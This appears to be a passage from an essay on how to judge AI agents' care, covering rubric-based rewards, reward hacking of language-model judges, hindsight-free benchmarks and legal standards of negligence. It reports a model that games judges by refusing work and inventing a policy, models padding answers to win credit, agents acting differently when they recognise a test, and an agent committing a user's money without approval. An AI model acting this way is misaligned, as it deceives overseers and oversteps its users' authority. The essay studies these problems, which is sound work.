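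Some lessons seem to have misled the model because it applied them at the wrong time. After a failed backup, Qwen advised future agents to "immediately try the alternate backup tool in the same run". In the next session, it started with the alternate tool. The lessons also had an effect only when the model learned that the previous run had failed. When a model read a lesson about a failure but learned that the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

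Lucky successes did much less harm. When the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons, which came from the published system ReasoningBank, may explain the difference. After a failure, the model must "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which implies that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation directly.

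Two changes to the instructions lowered the rate of bad choices after a chance failure, which was originally 11.6%. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model. For example, Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the first change and 15.2% with the second.

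All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so it is unclear whether a model with the new instructions would still learn from a failure that showed a tool was really broken.

### Scoring conduct against a checklist

Developers who want faster verdicts can have a language-model judge grade each attempt against a checklist, often called a rubric. The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that the attempt meets divided by the total weight:

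reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of a criterion and cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the checklist for a migration gives a weight of 1 to making a backup that can be restored, 0.7 to counting the records afterwards and 0.3 to warning the operator about irreversible steps. An agent that does everything except count the records scores 1.3/2 = 0.65.

A checklist's content affects how well it works for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Training with checklists that another model wrote for each question raised the score to 32.0%, or 35.9% when that other model was given a good answer to consult. Checklists written by people gave 34.8%. In a separate comparison, using one generic list for every question worked less well because it left out what each question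 required. A criterion such as "the agent was careful" would probably be just as unhelpful. To write checklists for reasonable care, a model could consult reviewers' rulings on earlier cases instead of good answers.

A checklist can also be combined with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes research in which the combination worked better than either alone. For example, a program can test whether a backup restores correctly, and a judge can then consider whether the agent should have asked the operator before going ahead.

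### Learning to please the judge

The estimate of four runs per option assumes that the judge stays right 80% of the time. But training rewards whatever the judge approves of, even when the judge is wrong, so the judge may become less accurate as the agent learns. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria.

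As training went on, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. In medical training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected 39% of these new credits early on and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, treated hints as explicit statements, or accepted statements on roughly the right topic.

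A judge that applies the checklist correctly can still reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

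The checklists may have caused this because about 90% of their weight went to what an answer should contain, and only about 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. But a checklist for a migration could easily have the same fault. An agent could earn credit by writing that it had considered a backup, listing ten risks and adding a warning, without protecting the data.

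Using a judge that reasons before scoring may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. When the judges scored without reasoning, they gave the trained models top marks, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave those models fell. When the judges reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like real progress.

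Liu and colleagues then read what one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had written. When asked for 350 words on the habits of successful people, it refused and claimed that a platform policy prohibited essays. It then invented the text of that policy and praised its own refusal. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. They repeatedly rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to help it detect the strategy, but none of the rewrites worked. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

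Checklists didn't prevent reward hacking in this study either. They brought the scores of non-reasoning judges closer to gpt-oss-120b's, but models still learned to exploit those judges. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But the trained model was much weaker than the judges it fooled, so a developer can't assume that a judge is safe just because it is more capable than the agent.

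*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at random in each training step, which makes it harder for a model to earn rewards with a fixed template. This can't help if the rubric never included an important criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases to study how models learn to exploit them, and develops a way to detect the exploitation from the training attempts.

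A developer can also stop training before the harm outweighs the gains. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the judge's scores kept rising to the end, though the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. The researchers found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the checklist. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

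Human reviewers can't score every attempt, but they can do the panel's job on a sample. The developer could regularly ask them to judge 100 recent migrations with the outcomes removed, and compare their verdicts with the judge's. That sample is enough to reveal a fall in agreement from 80% to 60%. If agreement fell that far, the developer could stop training and correct the judge.

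## How can an agent be tested when there is no answer key?

A developer can check whether an automated judge is still accurate by asking people to judge 100 recent migrations. The developer also needs to know whether the agent takes reasonable care, and no answer key exists for that. Competent engineers may disagree about whether an agent should have made a backup, and knowing that the data survived doesn't settle the question.

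Some of the most closely related work comes from medicine. In 2026, several research groups replayed patients' cases to language models piece by piece, and their methods and difficulties suggest how to test other agents.

### Freezing the record

A test can use real records, each cut off at the moment of decision. A summary written later would be shorter, but its author would already know which facts mattered. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* measured how much such summaries reveal, using data on 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital. In the main comparison, four language models read different versions of the same 1,053 cases and chose among 50 diagnosis groups.

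| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Triage notes from the patient's arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| A language model's summary, in the style that benchmarks use | 39.7% |
| The history in the hospital's discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting disease names from every version left these gaps unchanged. Other words still revealed the answer, such as "melena", the term for the black stools that internal bleeding can cause. A doctor who already knows about the bleeding is more likely to record that symptom. The researchers found the gaps while exploring the data, then confirmed them on 1,091 other patients using a rule they had fixed in advance.

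The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the data included no notes from the emergency doctor's first conversation with the patient, who might have mentioned the black stools then. Six agents that could order examinations also scored higher with the later texts, by 7.2 and 12.5 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. A record that includes later information may still be good enough for choosing between agents, but it exaggerates how well they would do in practice.

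For a migration, the equivalent mistake would be testing agents on an incident report that mentions the one disk warning that mattered but omits thousands of harmless log lines. The test should use the original log. A model may also remember later events from its training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) looks for this by checking each claim in a model's stated reasons, giving more weight to those that mattered more to the prediction.

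### Letting the agent look for more

Reasonable care also includes looking for facts that are easy to find, so the test has to let the agent ask questions and open files. But a fact that looks easy to find afterwards may have been hard to find at the time.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared foresight with hindsight in 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the whole file. In foresight, DeepSeek V3.2 saw only the patient's initial description and asked for one piece of information at a time. After three requests, it got 33.1% of the diagnoses right. In hindsight, the model saw all the facts except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful ones. A fresh session that received only the top three facts got 73.5% right.

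In one case, a 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. After six requests for facts, the model's diagnosis was still an infected joint. In hindsight, it picked out how he had injured the finger and the fact that he couldn't bend its tip, which led to the correct diagnosis of a torn tendon. Its sixth request was about an injury, but the program that supplied the facts found no match.

That program matched requests to facts by their wording, and only 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, which explains some of the gap. But when Ling limited the hindsight sessions to the number of facts the model had obtained, their accuracy was still 63.0%. In a subset of 120 cases, letting the model choose from a menu of 103 questions did not change its accuracy after three requests.

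An earlier comparison of ten models used a different procedure and found a smaller gap. The models got 91.0% right with the whole file, 74.2% in foresight and 86.5% with facts chosen in hindsight, although the models choosing those facts could see the diagnosis.

Ling doesn't claim that better questions could close the whole gap, since nobody knows beforehand which answer will be decisive. A judge who has read the whole file can easily forget this, so judges should see the agent's requests in order, each with only the facts available at that point, and decide whether it was sensible.

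### A right answer by an unsafe route

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) judged an AI system step by step on 300 cases: 96 admissions to a Chinese heart department, 96 to an American one, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. They divided each case into checkpoints. At each one, the system saw only the evidence available by then, chose tests and treatments, and decided whether the patient could go home. When the timing of a result was uncertain, Chen and colleagues released it at the latest plausible point, so that any error would withhold information rather than reveal it too early.

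Reviewers with clinical backgrounds scored 1,372 decisions from a sample of 300 runs, rating each decision's potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). They considered what could foreseeably have happened to the patient, whether or not it did. Three reviewers scored each decision independently, and the middle score counted. If they disagreed widely, a senior physician decided.

Of the runs on the Chinese admissions that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases, though these tests covered only four of the seven systems. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese admissions, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was omitting something urgent. A test that checked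 only the final diagnosis would have missed these problems.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone catches a mistake. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of first errors, while explaining the problem and the remedy fixed 73.6%. But the system made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within two checkpoints after 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider. A test that ended once the system had fixed its first mistake would miss these later errors and overrate the system.

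The reviewers didn't see later evidence, but they all knew the patient's final diagnosis, which helped them recognise dangers that a system had overlooked. The language-model judge that rated every run also knew the diagnosis. It was given explicit rules against hindsight, but such instructions haven't worked reliably in other experiments. Nobody rated the decisions without knowing the diagnosis, so it is unclear how much hindsight raised the rates.

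### Keeping the judges' disagreement

In a pilot study, ten of Chen and colleagues' reviewers rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

Doctors agree much more on narrow questions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians checked answers against specific criteria written in advance, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.81. But experts may still disagree about which criteria to include.

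An agent that agrees with one expert panel may not agree with another. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second expert panel rescored 30 cases, and its safety scores agreed only weakly with the first panel's, at about 0.3 on two measures where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores from a group of language models were closer to the first panel's than the second panel's were. The models were therefore good at predicting the first panel's scores, but the second panel might have set a different standard for them to match.

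A test can keep disagreement among raters as data. Suppose ten engineers read the frozen record of a migration and rate four possible actions, without knowing which one the agent chose.

| Act | Too little care | Acceptable | More care than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the backup | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Make a backup | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Make a backup and a second copy | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse the task | 0 | 1 | 9 |

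The full counts show that four of the ten engineers would accept skipping the backup, whereas a majority vote would treat it as wrong, as if all ten had condemned it. The last column shows over-compliance, so an agent can't do well by refusing every task. Over a few hundred records, the developer can report how many of the agent's acts nearly every judge accepts, how many nearly every judge rejects, and how many divide them.

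Medical educators have used a similar idea for decades. In a script concordance test, a student reads about a patient, receives a new fact and says how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. An answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. If six of ten experts chose one answer and three chose another, the first earns full credit and the second earns half. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* turned 750 such questions into a test for language models. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that overconfidence often made the models do worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training.

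*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,618 real moral dilemmas with the spread of people's judgments on each. Researchers can compare a model's judgments with the whole spread instead of the majority view.

### Measuring the outcome gap

Judges in a test can evaluate an agent without knowing the outcome, but the people who eventually judge it will usually know. A developer can measure how much the outcome affects judgments by giving similar judges the same record with opposite outcomes.

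Suppose the record states the chance of a loss, so that the outcome tells the judges nothing more about the risk. The developer randomly divides 120 engineers into three groups of 40. The first group reads that the migration destroyed the data, the second that the data survived, and the third nothing about the outcome. In the first group, 22 engineers condemn the agent for skipping the backup, compared with 10 in the second and 12 in the third. The outcome gap is

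22/40 − 10/40 = 55% − 25% = 30 percentage points.

When no outcome was given, 30% condemned the agent. So 25 points of the gap come from harsher judgment after a loss and only 5 from leniency after a success.

With groups this small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 50 points. Narrowing it to five points either way would take almost 670 engineers per group. The study would need fewer engineers if each one judged many different records and saw each record with only one outcome. One engineer's verdicts aren't fully independent, so the analysis would have to allow for that.

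If the judge is a language model, each version of the record can go to a fresh session. The developer should look at the outcome gap on each record as well as the average, because opposite errors can cancel out in the average. A judge can have no gap on any record and still be bad, for example if it condemns every agent.

### Asking the agent to predict the verdict

Before it acts, the agent can state the probability p that a randomly chosen judge will find its act acceptable. This tests something that Patel and colleagues' study of reasonable amounts left open, which is whether models know how widely people's judgments vary. Let o be 1 if the judge accepts the act and 0 if not. The Brier score is

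(p − o)².

The score is the squared error of the agent's prediction, so lower is better. An agent that gives a 0.9 chance that the judge will accept the act scores 0.01 if the judge accepts it and 0.81 if the judge condemns it. An agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Ling used a version that adds up the squared errors across several possible diagnoses.

Suppose seven of ten judges accept an act. An agent that said 0.9 has an average score of (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. An agent that said 0.7 scores 0.21, and no other prediction would score better. In general, if a share q of the judges accept the act, the average score is

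(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the agent's error. The second part comes from disagreement among the judges, and no prediction can reduce it. If two agents are tested on different records, a developer should therefore compare only the first part. Otherwise, the agent with the more controversial cases will look worse.

A good Brier score doesn't show good conduct. Suppose 90% of judges accept each of a careful agent's acts, and the agent always predicts a 90% chance of acceptance. Its average score is 0.09. A reckless agent takes risks that only 5% of judges accept, and it always predicts a 5% chance. Its average score is 0.0475, which is better because lower scores are better and its verdicts are easier to predict. An agent trained to improve this score could learn to choose acts with predictable verdicts, including outrageous ones.

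The developer should report the agent's conduct separately from its predictions of how judges will see it, but comparing the two can help explain a failure. An agent that expects condemnation and goes ahead anyway probably understands the standard but doesn't follow it. If it confidently expects approval and most judges condemn it, it has misjudged what they require. Asking for a prediction may make the agent more careful than usual, so the developer should have it handle some records without asking for a prediction.

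### Scoring the reasoning

Judges can also assess how an agent reached its decision. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral dilemmas on which people can defend different conclusions. In one, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for assessing reasoning about these cases, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). Reasoning gains credit for desirable features, such as identifying who would be affected, and loses it for undesirable ones, such as recommending something illegal. A language model judges which criteria the reasoning meets.

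To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, though a modest bias could go undetected in a sample this small.

The 14 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were best at avoiding harmful recommendations. They met 72.0% to 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding them, and 26.9% to 65.1% of the criteria for weighing considerations logically. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results on tests of mathematics and coding.

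Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they write out more of their reasoning and so mention more of what the criteria cover. The score therefore depends partly on what a model writes down. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee good conduct, so the developer still has to test what the agent does.

### What such tests miss

Adding judges reduces random error but not errors they all share. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three language models agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians about when models had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But the panel counted 55.8% of 95 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the clinicians. It too rarely recognised when a model had merely avoided the issue, and a majority vote couldn't correct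 this because the judges shared the error.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the language-model judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' ratings implied a rate of 23.5%. The researchers used clinicians' ratings of a sample of the runs to correct the judge's estimate. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 1,000 decisions. Clinicians check 50 of the flagged decisions and confirm 20, then check 50 of the others and find 5 unsafe. The corrected estimate is 500 × 20/50 + 500 × 5/50 = 250 unsafe decisions, or 25%. This method can't correct a mistake that the clinicians share.

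An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues told the systems they were in a retrospective simulation. Some of the models that attacked real systems during Anthropic's evaluations had written that those systems were simulated, so it can be hard to tell how such a model would act if it believed the consequences were real. A developer can run the same record with and without signs of a test and compare the results. But similar conduct is reassuring only if the agent believed the version without those signs was real work, and its written reasoning may not show whether it did.

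A few hundred records also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If an agent causes no disaster in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The choice of cases can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues' American cases, for example, included only patients who survived and never needed intensive care.

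Developers can write records that contain a rare danger, such as a database that holds the only copy of a hospital's files. They should report the results on these records separately, because one catastrophic act barely changes an average over 300 records. Such tests can show how an agent handles the danger, but not how often the agent will encounter it.

Competent judges will remain divided on some records, however many of them the developer asks. If half the engineers would accept skipping a backup, a ranking that puts one choice above the other mostly reflects who was on the panel. The developer can leave these records out of the ranking and use them to test whether the agent recognises the disagreement and asks the operator when doing so would take little effort. The choice of judges also affects which cases look divided, since ten engineers might all accept a risk that would be unacceptable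 to the customers whose data is at stake.

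## Should AI agents be held to the human standard?

Suppose half of a panel of engineers would accept skipping a backup and half would condemn it. An agent that skips it can't know which verdict it will get, so condemning it may seem unfair. The objection applies to people as much as to AI agents, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to fault someone for breaking a norm only if they could have known beforehand what it required.
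2. A standard gets its content for a particular case only when someone judges the act.
3. So nobody can know beforehand what a standard requires.
4. So it is never fair to fault anyone for breaking a standard.

The conclusion would excuse even Menlove, whose neighbours had warned him about his haystack. The first premise is hard to reject, so the mistake must be in the second premise or in the step from the second to the third.

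### Fair notice

A law passed today can't guide what people did yesterday. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller counts retroactive laws among eight ways of failing to make law at all. But he accepted some of them. In his example, a state requires a special stamp on marriage certificates and fails to supply the stamps, and a later law corrects the injustice by validating the marriages. Fuller also accepted that a court must decide a dispute about an unclear law, even though its ruling applies to something that has already happened. He thought lawmakers are sometimes clearest when they borrow a common-sense standard from daily life.

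On this view, people already have the ordinary idea of due care before they act, so a court that applies it isn't inventing a norm afterwards. An operator can't use this defence for condemning an agent that breached a house policy nobody had described to it.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why some late decisions are unavoidable. Hart considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture, and he thought all general norms have it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in every case. Someone has to choose between a quiet park and the child's fun when the case comes up.

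The same is true of due care. A driver gives up almost nothing by stopping to look and listen for traffic, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Hart accepted that people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what the standard required of them, but he pointed out that even very general standards have plain cases. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of its records to save a minute, it is clear without a verdict that the agent was careless. The second premise is therefore true only of borderline cases.

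Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that people interpret a rule by the aim of the whole provision, not by the standard meaning of single words. His example was a working army truck that local people want to mount in a park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but that doesn't settle whether a rule against vehicles in the park forbids it. If Fuller is right, an agent that understands why a norm exists can predict more verdicts than one that compares words with typical examples. But it might also wrongly decide that a rule doesn't apply when the operator meant it literally.

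Fair notice matters most in criminal law. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand or for officials to apply consistently. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities such as sugar. Yet in *Nash v. United States* (1913), it allowed criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Holmes remarked that a man's fate often depends on whether his judgment on some matter of degree matches the jury's later judgment. One difference is that courts had long experience of judging restraints of trade, but no accepted measure of a fair price for sugar. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in civil laws, because the consequences of a mistake are usually less severe.

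The usual reply to the objection is that people can predict most applications of a standard. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that few disputes lead to a lawsuit, which suggests that people mostly agree on what is reasonable. This is weak evidence, since few patients injured by negligence file a claim, but the reply doesn't depend on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, 80 were plainly careless, and reviewers condemned 10 of the 20 disputed ones. The objection could therefore excuse at most 10 of the 90 blameworthy deletions.

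Even in those cases, the agents may have known that they were close to the limit. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a truck carrying a dangerous chemical exploded in a tunnel under the Hudson River. A regulation required drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", and the company argued that this was too vague. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that anyone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct can fairly bear the risk of crossing the line. This is a good answer when keeping well clear is easy, but it is less convincing for an agent whose operator may fault it for refusing a task as well as for taking risks, because avoiding one fault makes the other more likely.

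### When the sanction is retraining

Fair notice mainly protects people from penalties they had no chance to avoid. After a bad verdict, an AI agent usually faces retraining or withdrawal, and a company pays any damages. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the people and companies that use AI are always the responsible parties. The best reasons for the law to be lenient and consider what someone actually knew or intended are to protect liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent acts. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Otherwise people might be afraid to join public debate. Ayres and Balkin think neither reason applies to current AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and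 can't be frightened into silence.

They may be too quick to dismiss the second reason, since badly set penalties in training could also deter a model from harmless tasks.

A company can still complain of an unfair surprise, but it can also take legal advice, test its agent, buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability just by saying that it acted autonomously.

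Failing to foresee the exact accident is also a weak defense for a company. Rane cites *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even if not one caused by a burning rat. A developer that knows its agents sometimes behave erratically is in a similar position. Yao accepts that this kind of reasoning can show that a developer owed some duty of care, but doubts that it can settle how to divide the fault between developer and user.

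Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers sanctions on the agent itself, such as disabling it, confiscating its assets or modifying it, but doubts that such threats would deter systems whose motives may be very unlike those of people or companies. Retraining can work without deterrence because it changes the agent's behaviour directly.

The remaining objection is mostly about guidance. A penalty for a borderline act teaches an agent little and may teach it the wrong lesson, such as to refuse similar tasks. Hart describes one remedy. If a legislature can set only a vague standard, such as a "safe system" of work, it may postpone penalties until a regulator has specified what the standard means for each industry. An operator could likewise treat the first verdict on a new kind of case as a precedent and penalise only later breaches. But developers would then have less reason to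 think about new situations in advance, and thousands of copies might cause the same harm before the first verdict. The exemption should therefore exclude plain cases, and victims should still receive compensation.

### Three proposed standards

Rane proposes judging AI conduct by the reasonable person standard, the test from negligence law, wherever an AI system does work that people would otherwise do. A model's history of erratic behaviour would be no excuse. Rane treats the standard as a minimum and would consider the type of mistake as well as the number. Suppose two agents each damage one record in 1,000, one by leaving it blank and the other by filling it with plausible invented values. Their error rates are the same, but a colleague can find and repair the blanks much more easily. Rane doesn't apply the standard to systems confined to tasks such as playing Go or predicting the shapes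 of proteins, where solutions that no human would think of are useful.

Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems to follow the laws that would apply to a human who did the same thing, whether or not those laws apply to the system. For example, an agent marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims. This standard covers much more than reasonable care, and it changes automatically as legislatures and courts change the law. They call it a lower bound because plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

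The law can also be too strict a target. Lawmakers often expect that people will occasionally break a rule and that it won't always be enforced. A self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law would keep to the speed limit even in a medical emergency. Kolt and colleagues think that an AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, so somebody has to decide when the law should stop being the lower bound.

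Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard applies to the design of a system instead of its individual acts. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. To meet it, a developer must build a system that does four things:

- Before any high-risk act, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, the agent describes the act and asks the user to confirm it.
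- When it gives advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- It keeps logs that reveal any tampering.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court might need experts in machine learning to decide whether the agent negotiated reasonably. But it could tell from the code and logs whether the agent had to get approval before committing the user's money. The second question also leaves less room for hindsight bias, because the answer depends on what was in place before the deal.

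The four features are easy to check for, but a system can have all of them and still do careless work. Yao acknowledges that users may approve requests out of habit and calls for experiments, since nobody has yet tested the standard. A court applying it would also still have to decide which acts were high-risk and how much checking was proportionate to the danger.

| Standard | Question about the database migration | What it could miss |
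|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person | Would a careful engineer have made a backup? | Harm that arises only when many copies act alike |
| Law as a lower bound | Would a human who did this have broken any law, including privacy law? | Harmful conduct that is legal |
| Reasonable Agent Standard | Did the agent have to ask before an irreversible step, and is there a reliable log of the answer? | Careless work after the operator has approved the plan |

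An operator could apply all three, since a well-designed agent can still act badly, and a lawful act can still be unwise.

### Stricter, laxer or the same?

The same standard can require more precautions of an AI agent than of a person. Suppose that reading every log before a migration would take an engineer ten hours and an agent one minute, and would prevent an expected loss of half an hour. Under Hand's formula, the engineer may skip the logs but the agent must read them. One argument for a stricter standard is that agents know more and work faster than people, but the existing standard already accounts for how much of a burden a precaution is to whoever would take it.

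The number of copies is a better reason for extra duties, but those duties fall on the developer. Suppose a flaw in how an agent copies records wastes an average of 0.1 hours per migration, and finding it takes 500 hours of testing. An engineer who has the same habit and performs 20 migrations a year would save only 2 hours a year by finding it, so nobody would expect the engineer to do that much testing. A developer whose copies of the agent perform 100,000 migrations would save 10,000 hours.

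Copies can also fail together. If each of 1,000 engineers independently has a 1% chance of losing a database on a given day, they will lose about ten between them. If 1,000 copies of an agent instead share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing that day, they will probably lose nothing, but they will lose all 1,000 databases if the fault appears. The average loss is the same, but a repair team that can restore 50 databases a day could handle the engineers' losses and not the loss of all 1,000 at once. Kolt warns that different agents may make correlated errors because they rely on a handful of base models, and that billions of small, individually harmless decisions could be destructive in combination. A reviewer who judges one act at a time could miss both dangers.

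The case for a laxer standard is that agents often lack context. An engineer may know from a chat over lunch that the sales team needs the database tonight, while an agent knows only what its instructions and files contain. This excuse carries little weight in negligence law. Tilley (2022) argues that many negligence doctrines treat a failure to perceive a situation properly or put it in context as a sign of carelessness. An agent that lacks context can often ask for it. If the agent had no easy way to learn a fact, that fact isn't in the decision record, so the ordinary standard already excuses not knowing it.

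A customer who loses medical records is equally badly off whether a person or a program lost them, which is one reason to hold both to the same standard. Ayres and Balkin argue that people generally shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Otherwise companies would have a reason to make the switch even when it did more harm than good. Suppose courts required engineers to make backups but let AI agents skip them, and customers bore any loss for which the company wasn't liable. A company that switched to agents would save an hour per migration, but its customers' expected losses would rise by two hours.

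A harsher standard for AI agents could also do harm. Suppose an agent loses data in one migration in 200, compared with one in 100 for a careful engineer. If the company must compensate customers for every loss the agent causes, but only for losses an engineer causes through carelessness, it pays nothing for the careful engineer's losses. It may therefore keep using engineers, even though its customers would lose data half as often with the agent. This objection applies only if agents face strict liability and engineers don't.

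According to Ramakrishnan, legal scholars have mostly been hostile to using negligence for AI, and much of their work predates the large models behind today's agents. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits these models better than the alternatives, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. On balance, the arguments favour applying one standard of care to people and agents, while taking the agent's real abilities into account. Developers would also have a duty to look for faults that all copies of an agent share.

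### Who should give the verdict?

In plain cases, any competent and unbiased judge will reach much the same verdict, but in borderline cases such judges may disagree. Hart wrote that when a regulator decides what counts as a fair rate, there may be no uniquely correct answer, only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Whoever makes such a choice needs both good judgment and the authority to make it.

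Courts have the strongest claim to that authority. They hear both sides, give reasons in public and apply laws that voters can change. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with the documents companies write for their own models, usually with little public input. But verdicts come too rarely and too late to train an agent on.

Developers can judge quickly and have the logs, but they would be judging their own products. Yao points out that the company most likely to be liable also controls the main evidence, and suggests that courts should count missing or selective logs against it.

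Members of the public have a special claim to be consulted about what ordinary people consider reasonable. Rane argues that laypeople must be able to understand and challenge decisions about what is reasonable for AI systems. It also matters which people a developer asks. Rane gives the example of a system that looks for poachers in drone footage of African national parks. Farmers next to a park often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory might mistake the farmers for poachers. A survey of Americans probably wouldn't reveal this problem.

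Language models can judge far more cases, but one built on the same base model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots. Kolt also warns that if very capable models write the norms, those norms might require precautions against more risks than any human could monitor. Models already have some influence over norms. Kolt notes that Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour.

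Models could grade the clear cases, while people who don't know the outcomes check a sample of those grades and decide the borderline cases. Anyone harmed could still go to court. If the court disagreed with the earlier verdict, the developer would need to correct the language-model judge as well as the agent, or later versions of the agent would keep learning from verdicts the court had rejected.
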